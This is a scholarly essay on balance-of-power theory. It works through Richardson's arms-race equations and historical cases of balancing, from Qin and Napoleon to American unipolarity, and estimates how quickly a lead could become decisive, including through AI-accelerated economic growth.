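dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, the term *ky* means that the first state adds arms faster the more arms *y* its rival has, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term *ax* represents how much the state's own arms slow its buildup, because they cost money and wear people out, and *a* measures this fatigue and expense. The constant *g* stands for grievances or ambitions that would make the state arm even if its rival had no arms. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for the second state.

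Armaments stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, so that *ax = ky + g* and *by = lx + h*. Solving the two together gives:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

To see whether the states return to this point after a disturbance, let *u* and *v* be their distances from it. The grievances cancel, leaving du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. If both distances grow or shrink at the same constant rate *r*, then (r + a)(r + b) = kl, which rearranges to:

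r² + (a + b)r + (ab − kl) = 0

With all the coefficients positive, this equation has two real solutions, which add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, their product is positive and their sum negative, so both are negative and any disturbance dies away. If ab is less than kl, one of them is positive and the disturbance grows. The condition for stability is therefore **ab > kl**, which means that fatigue has to outweigh reaction. If one state adds a unit of arms, the other reacts, and the first state's response to that reaction eventually adds another kl/ab of a unit to its own arms. The race calms down only if this fraction is less than one.

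With a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3, g = h = 1 and time in years, ab is 0.25 and kl is 0.09, so the race is stable. The resting point is (0.5 + 0.3) / 0.16, or 5 for each state. If k and l rise to 0.6, kl becomes 0.36, which is more than ab, and both states' levels grow without limit. The table shows both cases, starting from zero.

| Year | Arms of each state, k = l = 0.3 | Arms of each state, k = l = 0.6 |
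|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 63.9 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 190.9 |

Holding arms steady at 5 takes constant work. Each year, each state's reaction adds 1.5, its grievances add 1, and fatigue removes 2.5. The amount lost to fatigue can be thought of as old equipment that the state scraps. Each side is replacing half its arsenal every year to stay where it is, much as state and society must both keep running in the "Red Queen" account of politics within a country. If one side stopped adding arms altogether, after two years it would have about 1.8 and its rival about 4.2.

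In the runaway case, the two states stay exactly equal throughout. Even if one began with more arms, the gap would shrink at a rate of a + k, or 1.1 a year, while the total kept growing. By year 30, each state would be nearly forty times as heavily armed as in the stable case, but Waltz's comparison of distributions would not distinguish the two cases because both have equal sides.

Richardson tested the idea on the arms race between France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other from 1909 to 1913. The yearly increases in their combined spending, plotted against the total, fell close to a straight line, as his equations imply. But there were only four points, which many other models would also fit. He said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

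The equations also leave out the hardest parts of the loop: secrecy, argument over intentions and shipyard delays. Each state sees the other's arms exactly and reacts at once, which is why the gap closes so quickly. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how long a real correction takes.

### The objection that it fits any outcome

The most damaging criticism of the process reading is that it may be compatible with any outcome. A restored balance counts as successful correction, while a failure to restore one can be blamed on states that didn't notice the threat, misjudged it, relied on others to respond or built up too slowly. Kaplan raised this problem with his own model. He saw a danger that it could be "fudged to explain almost any set of facts", because so many factors vary at once and terms such as "limited objective" are so vague. Neville Chamberlain's government, for instance,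 took some measures against Germany, but there is no rule for deciding whether weak measures count as balancing.

The political scientist John Vasquez made a similar charge in 1997 against realist research on balancing as a whole. When states failed to balance as predicted, he argued, scholars added new concepts, such as buck-passing or balancing against threats, and counted those cases as support. His book *The Power of Power Politics* has a chapter on this research. His criticism is fair against anyone who names the failed step only after seeing the result, but it has less force against a claim made in advance about which step will fail and when.

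Such claims are possible because historians can often find out when a new weapon appeared, when a rival's officials first reported it, when the money for a response was voted and when the answering weapon entered service. A process theorist could then predict, before checking the dates, that lags will be longer where the growth is easier to hide, where more states have to agree, or where the threatened government is divided. If lags were unrelated to any of these, the theory would be in doubt.

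The conditions for coalitions can be tested in the same way. Kaplan's model would be less credible if coalitions against a leading state formed just as readily among states divided by ideology, as would Copeland's theory if secure states that expected to keep rising had started most of the major wars. According to Wikisum, Copeland's theory was inspired by the 1914 case as well as tested on it, so he cannot rely too heavily on that case, but his book also examines other wars.

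These tests will never be very precise. Kaplan points out that an economist can compare many markets at the same time, while a student of international politics has to compare different periods, and almost everything changes from one period to the next. There are probably enough cases to tell whether divided governments respond more slowly than united ones. Estimating how rivals respond to an unusually fast-growing leader is harder, because there have been few such leaders.

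## What the historical record shows

Most of the evidence about balancing comes from Europe after 1495, where no state ever conquered all the others. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, considered this a poor basis for a general theory. To check Waltz's claim that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", they and six other scholars examined other periods.

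### Eight systems outside modern Europe

The case studies cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome (two studies), ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. They used a strict definition of balancing, which included only efforts to stop a power that might dominate the whole system. A king who joined the strongest state to fight a hated neighbour counted as bandwagoning, even if the neighbour was the more immediate danger.

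In another respect the test was lenient. One state came to dominate in case after case, so a test of outcomes alone would have refuted the theory. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also asked whether rivals had armed, allied or copied the leader's methods but lost for reasons outside the theory. Some rivals did try to resist. In 853 BCE about a dozen kings fought the Assyrians at Qarqar, in Syria, and seem to have halted them for a time, but two centuries later Assyria ruled most of the region.

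In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) found no general tendency towards balance over more than 2,000 years of politics. The book's last chapter extends the comparison to a larger set of systems by counting the decades each spent with one, two or several great powers. Balance was not the normal condition on that count either.

One reason given for failed balancing is that rivals may not know which state to fear. If several powers hope to dominate, an alliance against one of them can help another succeed. In 201 BCE Pergamon and Rhodes asked Rome for help against Philip V of Macedon. Rome defeated Philip within four years, abolished the Macedonian monarchy in 168, and came to dominate the Greeks who had asked for its help.

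Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni objected in 2009 that these results did not refute balance-of-power theory, and that the team had tested too simple a version of it. A theory that says states tend to balance is consistent with many cases in which the strongest state won anyway. The team defended its test in a published reply, but its best argument was already in the book, where it argued that if theorists claim balancing works in every age, evidence from every age counts. This argument seems right against Waltz's stronger statements, but not against Ruggie's weaker version of the theory.

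The book also explains why Europe may be a misleading guide. The German historian Ludwig Dehio noticed that whenever one state came close to dominating the centre of Europe, powers from the edge, above all Russia and the United States, intervened against it. A system that covers the whole world has no edge from which new powers could enter.

### Europe since 1495, on land and at sea

In a 2005 article covering 1495 to 1999, Jack Levy and William Thompson examined how strong a leading European state had to be before other great powers allied against it. They used army size to measure the leading state's share of the great powers' strength. Treistman (2017), in *The Preemptive Paradox*, a dissertation on how great powers treat newcomers, reports their main finding that balancing was more probable when one state held at least a third of total military capabilities, but not when it held less.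 Treistman also cites Richard Rosecrance for a higher threshold of half the system's resources.

If Rosecrance is right, coalitions form at about the time they stop being strong enough to check the leader. On Levy and Thompson's view, rivals have as long as it takes the leader's share to rise from a third to a half. That is almost seventeen years if the leader gains one percentage point a year, and little more than three if it gains five.

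*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) finds that great powers balanced against land powers close to hegemony in Europe, but not against sea powers that posed a comparable threat of dominance in the wider world. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010) finds that as power in the global maritime system became more concentrated, coalitions against the leading sea power became rarer and smaller, and great powers allied with it more often than against it.

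Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. An army that can reach Vienna can also occupy it, whereas the Royal Navy could blockade a continental rival but could not annex it. Many states also profited from trade that the British fleet protected.

In a 2011 exchange with Levy and Thompson, David Blagden questioned how far sea powers and continental powers differ for balancing theory, and they defended the distinction. His doubt has some support. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain during the American War of Independence, and Germany began building a large battle fleet against it in 1898. A count of alliances would omit the German fleet, though it was certainly balancing. But Levy and Thompson claim only that coalitions against sea powers were less frequent, and a few counterexamples do not refute that.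 If they are right, a state whose lead looks commercial could pass the one-third mark without provoking much of an alliance.

### Qin: a century of warning, used badly

In the fourth century BCE, seven large states competed for what is now northern and central China. By 221 BCE, Qin had conquered the other six. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui dates the start of Qin's rise to 356 BCE. Until then Qin had been rather weak, and between 419 and 385 it had lost much territory to neighbouring Wei. Then its rulers began a series of reforms. They removed the nobility from government, registered the population down to individual households, granted land to all registered men, taxed most of what they produced above subsistence, and introduced universal conscription.

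Qin copied most of this from earlier reformers, especially Wei, but applied their methods more thoroughly. As a result, it went from starting 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357 BCE to starting 51 of the 95 between 356 and 221 BCE. It won 47 of those 51.

The other six states saw the case for an alliance against Qin. Diplomats proposed one, called *hezong*, in the 330s and 320s, and a few alliances formed. But Qin fought 51 wars of expansion and faced only eight allied responses. It defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three beat it, but not badly enough to stop its expansion. Meanwhile the six states fought 27 wars among themselves, and Qin often invaded a state whose army was already busy elsewhere.

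Qin also worked hard to keep its opponents apart. In 312 BCE Chu and Qi, then the two strongest states, were allied against it. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned campaigns, lost both, and lost 600 *li* of his own territory. Some of these stories come from texts compiled long afterwards, so the details may be embellished.

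The other states' slowness was excusable, because for decades Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin, which did not catch up with it until 288. On Hui's account, Qin became the unmistakable threat only when an alliance crushed Qi in 284, which was 72 years after the reforms began. By 257 Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and the others could no longer match it even together. They had 27 years to act between those two dates and used them badly. In 279 Zhao, which still had a strong army, agreed to a peace that left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu. Qin attacked Zhao in 262.

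By then a response was also harder to make. All six states had tried reforms earlier, but all except Zhao had suffered heavy defeats by 284. Qin made recovery harder by taking land and killing large numbers of captured and defeated soldiers. Waiting therefore weakened later responses, because each defeat reduced what the surviving states could put into the next one. Models that treat the lag as a fixed number of years omit this effect.

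Qin could still be beaten when it held half the territory. In 247 BCE an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and the alliance dissolved. Hui regards unification as more or less inevitable only after that. The final wars began in 236, and between 230 and 221 Qin conquered the remaining states one at a time.

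### The coalitions against Napoleon

France gained its lead much faster than Qin did. In August 1793 the revolutionary government ordered mass conscription, which gave it larger and cheaper armies than those of kings who relied on long-serving professionals and hired troops. France's enemies also recognized the threat much sooner than Qin's had. Austria and Prussia were already at war with France, and Britain, Spain and the Dutch had joined them earlier that year.

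The early response failed because the great powers did not fight together for long. Prussia made peace in 1795 and stayed out in 1805, when Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz. He beat Prussia in 1806, and Russia made peace and became his ally in 1807. Austria fought him in 1809 with no other great power beside it on the continent. In 1812 Prussia and Austria sent troops for his invasion of Russia. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria were not all at war with him at once until August 1813, after that invasion had destroyed most of his army. They took Paris the following March and defeated him for good at Waterloo in June 1815. The full coalition formed twenty years after France introduced mass conscription, although some coalition had existed for much of that time.

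Scholars disagree about how much balancing contributed to Napoleon's defeat. John Vasquez argues that overexpansion defeated him rather than balancing. Hui answers that a ruler who wants to dominate everyone must eventually attack neutrals and allies too, so the attack on Russia was not simply an avoidable blunder. In her view, Napoleon had weaker means than Qin and faced stronger opposition.

Napoleon depended on allies, who supplied half of the 600,000 men he sent into Russia. Qin raised an army of the same size from its own people to conquer Chu, although France may have had more inhabitants than all the Chinese states together. A ruler who needs defeated states as allies cannot massacre their armies, so those states can recover. Napoleon limited the Prussian army to 42,000 men in 1808. Five years later, after reforming its army and introducing conscription, Prussia fielded about 250,000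 men against him. Britain was out of his reach and could borrow enough to pay other states to fight him.

The success against France therefore owed much to luck and geography. If Napoleon had not marched on Moscow, or if Britain had been attached to the continent, the coalition of 1813 might have formed too late or not at all. Hui thinks that by 1810 France was close to putting Europe on the path China had taken, toward unification under a single state.

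### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States gained a much more sudden lead on 16 July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted four years and six weeks.

The Soviet Union began responding before the United States had a bomb. Soviet intelligence reported on British and American research during the war, and a small Soviet project was under way by 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already given Soviet agents a description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years, so the American monopoly would probably have ended in the early 1950s even without it.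 The copying worked because the Soviet Union also had capable physicists, captured German uranium, and a government willing to spend almost anything.

The United States misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, American intelligence considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible date, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

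The monopoly was also less useful than it sounds. According to figures the US government later declassified, it had nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, far too few to be sure of defeating a country the size of the Soviet Union, whose army could have overrun much of western Europe. By the time American production had risen, the Soviet Union was close to its own test. After that test, it needed about another twenty years to reach rough parity in long-range nuclear forces. But even a few bombs gave an attacker something to fear, so the Soviet Union had closed the most dangerous part of the gap first.

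| Leader | Lead opens | First organised response | Response strong enough to stop or match the leader | Time from opening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 356 BCE | 330s–320s BCE | 247 BCE, but it collapsed | 109 years | Qin conquers all six rivals by 221 BCE |
| France | 1793 | 1793 | 1813 | 20 years | France defeated in 1814 and 1815 |
| United States | 1945 | 1943, before the first test | 1949 | 4 years | Monopoly ends, but the United States stays ahead |

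In these three cases, rivals responded faster when the lead was more sudden. Three cases prove very little, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Hiroshima made the change in power obvious at once, whereas Qin's household registers did not look like a threat to Qi. A sudden lead can shorten the time rivals take to notice the danger and agree on it, but not the time they need to build a reactor or train an army, which sets a minimum on the response lag. The Soviet Union also needed no other state's consent, while the opponents of Qin and Napoleon had to hold an alliance together.

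### Underbalancing, and arming without allies

Governments often respond to a danger less than they could. In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), Randall Schweller calls this underbalancing and looks for its causes inside states. The causes he considers are disagreement among leaders about whether there is a threat and what to do about it, hostile factions among those leaders, a divided society, and a government's fear of losing power if it asks for sacrifices. France in the 1930s had most of these problems. Its politicians disagreed about whether Germany, the Soviet Union or the French left was the greatest danger, and its governments rarely lasted a year.

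Schweller's account explains why two states facing the same rising power may respond at very different speeds. It also implies that a leading state can slow its rivals' response by keeping them divided at home, as Qin did with bribes. But Britain was also divided in the 1930s, and it still rearmed. Schweller's factors therefore predict outcomes only if scholars measure them before they know the result, and the same is true of the steps in the process reading.

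A related obstacle to reform, according to Kaufman and colleagues, is that a state that wants to copy a more efficient rival usually has to take privileges away from people with strong reason to resist, such as nobles who command regiments or officials who have bought their posts. European kings spent centuries selling offices and borrowing on ruinous terms, and Hui thinks this weakness did as much as any coalition to prevent one of them from conquering the rest.

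Treistman found that established powers seldom acted to prevent the rise of a new great power, because they were more concerned about rivals who could already hurt them. In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France were busy with each other while Prussia rose. In the nineteenth, the United States came to dominate its own region without meeting a hostile coalition, and Britain later helped Japan modernise its navy. These decisions were often sensible at the time, but they mean that a response is least likely in the early years of a lead, when it would be easiest.

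In *Balancing in Neorealism* (2015), Joseph Parent and Sebastian Rosato take a more encouraging view and argue that critics have focused too much on alliances. On their reading, great powers regularly match one another's arms and copy successful military methods, but turn to allies only reluctantly. This preference makes sense because a state controls its own army and can't be sure an ally won't desert. The Soviet bomb and the Prussian reforms also fit this pattern.

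If they are right, the absence of a coalition is weak evidence that nobody is balancing. But arming does not help a state that is too small to keep up, and it takes longer the further behind a state has fallen. More arming would not have helped Qin's victims in 257 BCE. A theory that relies on internal balancing therefore works best when the leader has at least one rival of comparable size, as the United States did in 1945.

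### Why no coalition formed after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States gained a lead that no modern state had held before. In *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009) reported that in 2006 it had 46 per cent of the combined GDP of the seven countries they counted as major powers, and 66 per cent of their military spending. It spent about seven times as much on military research and development as Germany, Japan, France and Britain together. By Levy and Thompson's figure for land powers, a coalition against it should have been likely long before. Christopher Layne had predicted in 1993 that new great powers would restore multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. None of the other six major powers formed a military alliance against the United States, and three were its NATO allies.

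Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth think the United States' lead was too big for other states to balance. In their 2008 account, the pressure to balance rises with the leader's share only up to a threshold. Past that point, matching the leader costs so much, and a large enough coalition is so hard to hold together, that other states stop trying. Geography made balancing even harder. A Chinese buildup alarms Japan and India well before it worries the United States, so a state that tries to catch up with the United States may prompt its own neighbours to balance against it.

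This would explain the lack of balancing after 1991, but it's hard to test. In 1999 Wohlforth defined a unipolar system as one in which a counterbalance is impossible. If a coalition did balance against the leading power, the system would by definition not have been unipolar. The claim is informative only if someone specifies the threshold in advance.

The argument also depends on how fast power shifts. In an exchange published by the Cato Institute after the 2008 financial crisis, Brooks said that the American lead was very large and that "relative power shifts slowly". If so, a state beyond the threshold can expect to stay there for a long time. By the same reasoning, a state that gained strength quickly enough could cross the threshold before its rivals had done much, and they would then be discouraged from acting when they most needed to.

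Monteiro (2014), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, gives a different reason for the lack of balancing. States balance to survive, and a major power with nuclear weapons can already deter an invasion by the strongest state in the world. Russia and China could therefore tolerate a huge American advantage in aircraft carriers. Monteiro thinks that American preponderance could last if Washington accommodates the economic growth of its main competitors, above all China. He does not expect it to be peaceful, because countries without nuclear weapons lack this protection. The United States has fought several of them since 1991.

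The two explanations fit the same historical record but lead to different predictions about what would happen if nuclear deterrence weakened. On Monteiro's view, the major powers would have a strong reason to start balancing again, while on Brooks and Wohlforth's, they would still face the same costs and would probably hold back. Ikenberry and colleagues note that in 2006 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press questioned whether the Russian and Chinese deterrents were secure. If they were not, Monteiro's account is somewhat weaker. But governments act on what they believe, and neither Moscow nor Beijing behaved as though it expected a disarming strike.

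A third group held that states were balancing against the United States. Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that they were using softer means, such as diplomacy, international institutions and economic pressure, to obstruct American policy without confronting American forces. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion of Iraq at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory. According to a review of Paul's later book, *Restraining Great Powers* (2020), he attributes the change of method to norms against military expansion, strong institutions, and the size of the American lead.

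Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. Nexon also advised against dividing balancing into hard and soft, although he was willing to count some non-military methods as balancing. The opposition did not stop the invasion, which began in March 2003, or narrow the gap in strength. It may have made the war harder for the United States by denying it partners and legitimacy, but that does little to close a lead.

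### China and the end of unipolarity

The gap did narrow, mainly because China grew. At market exchange rates, China's economy was a fifth the size of the American one in 2006 and about three-quarters in 2021, though the ratio has since fallen. Its military spending rose from 9 per cent of the American total in 2006 to nearly a third in 2024, according to estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China did this with hardly any formal allies, which is what Parent and Rosato would expect.

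Scholars dispute whether the system is still unipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that it is, with the United States safely ahead of China and very far ahead of everyone else. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Joshua Shifrinson accepts that the United States is the most powerful country but argues that Brooks and Wohlforth's own preferred indicators show that unipolarity is over. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, also considers unipolarity over and thinks Waltz's kind of theory can help explain the change. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on systems with three great powers, counts Russia as the third.

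Some of this disagreement is about definitions, since a state with two-thirds of the leader's economy and a third of its military budget counts as a great power under some definitions and not others. The competing estimates still give a useful range for the response lag. *Modelski's Long Cycle Revisited* (2025) estimates that American capabilities were unrivalled for about two decades after the Soviet collapse. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, that period had lasted more than thirty years by 2023 and was not yet over. Either way, rebalancing took decades, during which the United States traded with its main challenger and did little to hold it back until the late 2010s.

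American conduct may now matter as much as Chinese growth. Walt (2026), in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, writes that other countries' reactions to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. This fits his older finding that states balance against threats more than against strength. For most of the period after 1991, the United States was stronger relative to the rest of the world than it is today, yet its allies mostly stayed aligned with it.

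## How fast a lead can grow before others respond

Rivals can check a growing lead only if their response lag is shorter than T, the time the lead takes to become decisive. Once their response takes effect, it must also be strong enough to stop the lead from growing.

T is easy to calculate when both sides grow steadily. Let R be the ratio of the leader's strength to the combined strength of its rivals. If the leader grows at a rate *g* and the rivals at a rate *h*, then R grows at the difference between them:

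R(t) = R₀ e^((g − h)t)

The lead becomes decisive when R reaches some threshold, R*. Taking logarithms gives the time this takes:

T = ln(R* / R₀) / (g − h)

Suppose a leader starts with half its rivals' combined strength, and its lead becomes decisive when it has twice their combined strength. Its strength relative to theirs must then double twice, from 0.5 to 2.

| The ratio doubles every | Time until the lead is decisive |
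|---|---|
| 10 years | 20 years |
| year | 2 years |
| 4 months | 8 months |

This leader starts with a third of the system's total strength, the share at which Levy and Thompson found that coalitions against European land powers became more likely. If its rivals then needed four years to respond, as the Soviet Union did to end the American nuclear monopoly, they would be in time only in the case where the lead grows most slowly. Twenty years, the time that passed before the full coalition against Napoleon formed, would be too long even in that case.

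T depends on the difference between the growth rates, so even a fast-growing leader can take a long time to pass the threshold. A leader growing at 45 per cent a year against rivals growing at 40 per cent needs nearly 28 years, the same as a leader growing at 5 per cent while its rivals stand still. A mistake about the threshold matters less than a mistake about the growth rates. If the lead became decisive at four times the rivals' strength instead of twice, T would increase only by the time the leader's relative strength takes to double once more, whereas doubling the difference in growth rates halves T.

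The formula also shows why a prompt response can fail. Suppose the ratio doubles every year and the rivals' countermeasures take effect after one year, when the two sides are level. If the countermeasures halve the difference in growth rates, the leader still passes the threshold, but in year three instead of year two. The rivals would have had to match the leader's growth rate just to hold the ratio steady.

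William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), give a reason to expect AI to shorten T more than the response lag. They think AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while human thought and official schedules would speed up much less. They imagine the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. At that speed, technology would advance during a four-year response as much as it once did in forty years. They accept that AI advisers could help governments decide faster. Rivals could also use AI to design their countermeasures, but legislatures would still have to vote and builders would still have to pour concrete.

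### When a lead feeds its own growth

The formula assumes that the difference in growth rates stays constant. Tom Davidson drops this assumption in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can automate both mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more labour by building computers and robots. The extra labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour, so growth would keep speeding up.

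In his simplest model there is no trade and no copying between countries, and each economy follows the same equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. The formula solves dY/dt = *k*Y², so the growth rate is *k*Y and an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With starting sizes of 2 and 1 and *k* = 0.01, the two economies grow as follows.

| t | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Growth rate of the larger | Growth rate of the smaller |
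|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% | 1.3% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% | 2.0% |

The larger economy becomes infinite at t = 50, so the model must break down before then. In the model, the smaller country gets little warning, because the ratio rises only from 2 to 3 in the first 25 years. The ratio reaches 6 after 40 years, whereas an analyst who assumed the initial one-point difference in growth rates would last would expect that to take about 110 years.

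These figures depend heavily on the square in dY/dt = kY². *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a more general form, in which dY/dt is proportional to Y^c. Growth speeds up whenever *c* is greater than 1, but the advantage of being larger can be much weaker than in Davidson's example. If *c* were 1.2, an economy twice as large as another would grow only about 15 per cent faster. The larger economy would have to grow to twelve times its original size before it was three times as large as the smaller one, whereas in Davidson's example it only has to double. Two economists could therefore agree that AI will cause explosive growth and still disagree about whether the leader will leave the others behind.

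Whether *c* exceeds 1 is disputed. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output depends on technology and on capital, which includes AI workers. Growth speeds up if β + λ/φ > 1, where β measures how much output rises when capital grows, and λ/φ measures how much technology improves in the long run when research effort grows, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 as the best available estimate of λ/φ for the United States, so β must be above 0.68. This condition is not demanding if AI can replace human workers.

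Yet Davidson concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. One reason is Baumol effects, in which the tasks that resist automation come to limit the whole economy. If AI designed houses instantly but people still had to build them, the number of houses would depend on the builders. Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether regulation and shortages of land and energy could limit growth. They give about even odds that, by the end of this century, automation will become widespread and world output will then grow by more than 30 per cent in a year. They warn against much confidence in that figure, because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

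### Why trade raises the bar to one half

Davidson's own objections to his model matter more for the balance of power, and the most important one for timing concerns trade. If countries trade freely, the unit that grows is the trading bloc, and the larger bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

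He thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent can't rise eightfold, so the comparison must apply to the ratio between the leader's output and everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73 per cent of the total. But Britain's rise took generations. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so staying together may be harder for a bloc than growing.

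No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines and materials from several countries, so a leader that suddenly cut off trade would lose a lot of output. Davidson expects a leader could accept that loss if its economy were doubling every year, or could withdraw from trade gradually. He is much less sure that it could stop rivals from copying its technology.

A further objection is that people would hesitate to join a bloc if they foresaw that some of its members could later exclude them. If a hundred people had equal shares of the world economy, 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Similarly, in the three-state model, the middle state refuses to help absorb the weakest because it would be next. Davidson answers that a shared ideology or binding agreements could hold a bloc together,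 and that a single country has a government to stop parts of it from breaking away. The answers about ideology and agreements seem optimistic, given that Prussia turned on Austria two years after fighting Denmark beside it.

In the Forethought essay, Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined, which he estimates at about $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its capital nine times, to $512 trillion. That would take nine months if its factories and robots could reproduce themselves every month. It would take nine years if they needed a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AGI, but he thinks the company might lose its monopoly within months or a few years. He called success unlikely but "surprisingly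 plausible", and later became less sceptical because a burst of software progress might produce AI well beyond AGI before the company began this expansion.

### What would make a lead decisive

Davidson is interested in economic growth because it could give a country a decisive strategic advantage without an attack on anyone. Bostrom counts an advantage as decisive only if it is enough for complete world domination. A country with 60 per cent of world output would be stronger than all the others together, but it could not necessarily make them obey. The threshold in the formula therefore depends on the kind of strength being compared and on what the weaker side can still do.

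A company whose AI model scores higher on a benchmark, such as a mathematics test, has better software. To turn this into power over others, somebody has to use the software to produce goods, build weapons or break into networks, and armed forces have to learn to fight with the results. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, alongside his colleague Nikita Lalwani, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that states rarely adopt a new technology as fast as it appears, because they first have to test it and rewrite their military doctrine.

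These delays give rivals more time to prepare, but they do not necessarily shrink the lead. Suppose one state has a model six months before its rival, and both need three years to turn it into weapons. The leader still fields the weapons six months earlier, but the rival may have three years' warning to look for a defence. Cyberattacks are a partial exception because they need no new factories, so a lead in software may become usable much sooner.

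Nuclear weapons may keep even a very large lead from becoming decisive. Winter-Levy put the American economy at about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give up anything its government considers vital, because the confrontation might end in nuclear war. Lalwani explained that this protection depends on a secure second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. The leading state could try to remove that capability by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, by disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, or by building missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that remained.

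Submarines make it very hard to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and the submarines are built to be quiet. AI might help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every submarine. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding each, independently of the others. Its chance of finding all ten would be only about 60 per cent. Missile launchers on land are easier for AI to find, since armies parade them in public and analysts have plenty of satellite images to train a system on. The defender can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI.

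An attacker also can't rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. A president would have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on the strength of a system that had never been tested in war, trusting that it had found every target. A cyberattack on command networks may be more plausible, but it is no easier to test.

This argument is persuasive if AI progress is gradual, but less so if it is very fast. Winter-Levy himself thinks the critical question is whether AI produces new military advantages faster than nuclear states can adapt, which could leave them vulnerable for a time. He adds that rivals might not notice. They would notice a state covering the ocean floor with sensors, but not one using AI to extract more from intelligence it already collected. Hiroshima was sudden but obvious, and the growth of Qin was hidden but slow. A breakthrough in processing intelligence could be both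 sudden and hidden, which would make it harder for rivals to respond.

The threat of nuclear retaliation protects only a state's most vital interests. It does not stop a leading state from outgrowing its rivals or taking over their export markets. A nuclear-armed state with a shrinking share of the world economy could remain independent for a long time and still lose most of its influence abroad.

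### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Arguments for a very short T usually rest on AI speeding up AI research. If AI helps its developers build better AI, the developer with the best system might improve its system faster than the others and use each gain to make the next. People call this recursive self-improvement, although they disagree about how much of the work AI has to do before the term applies.

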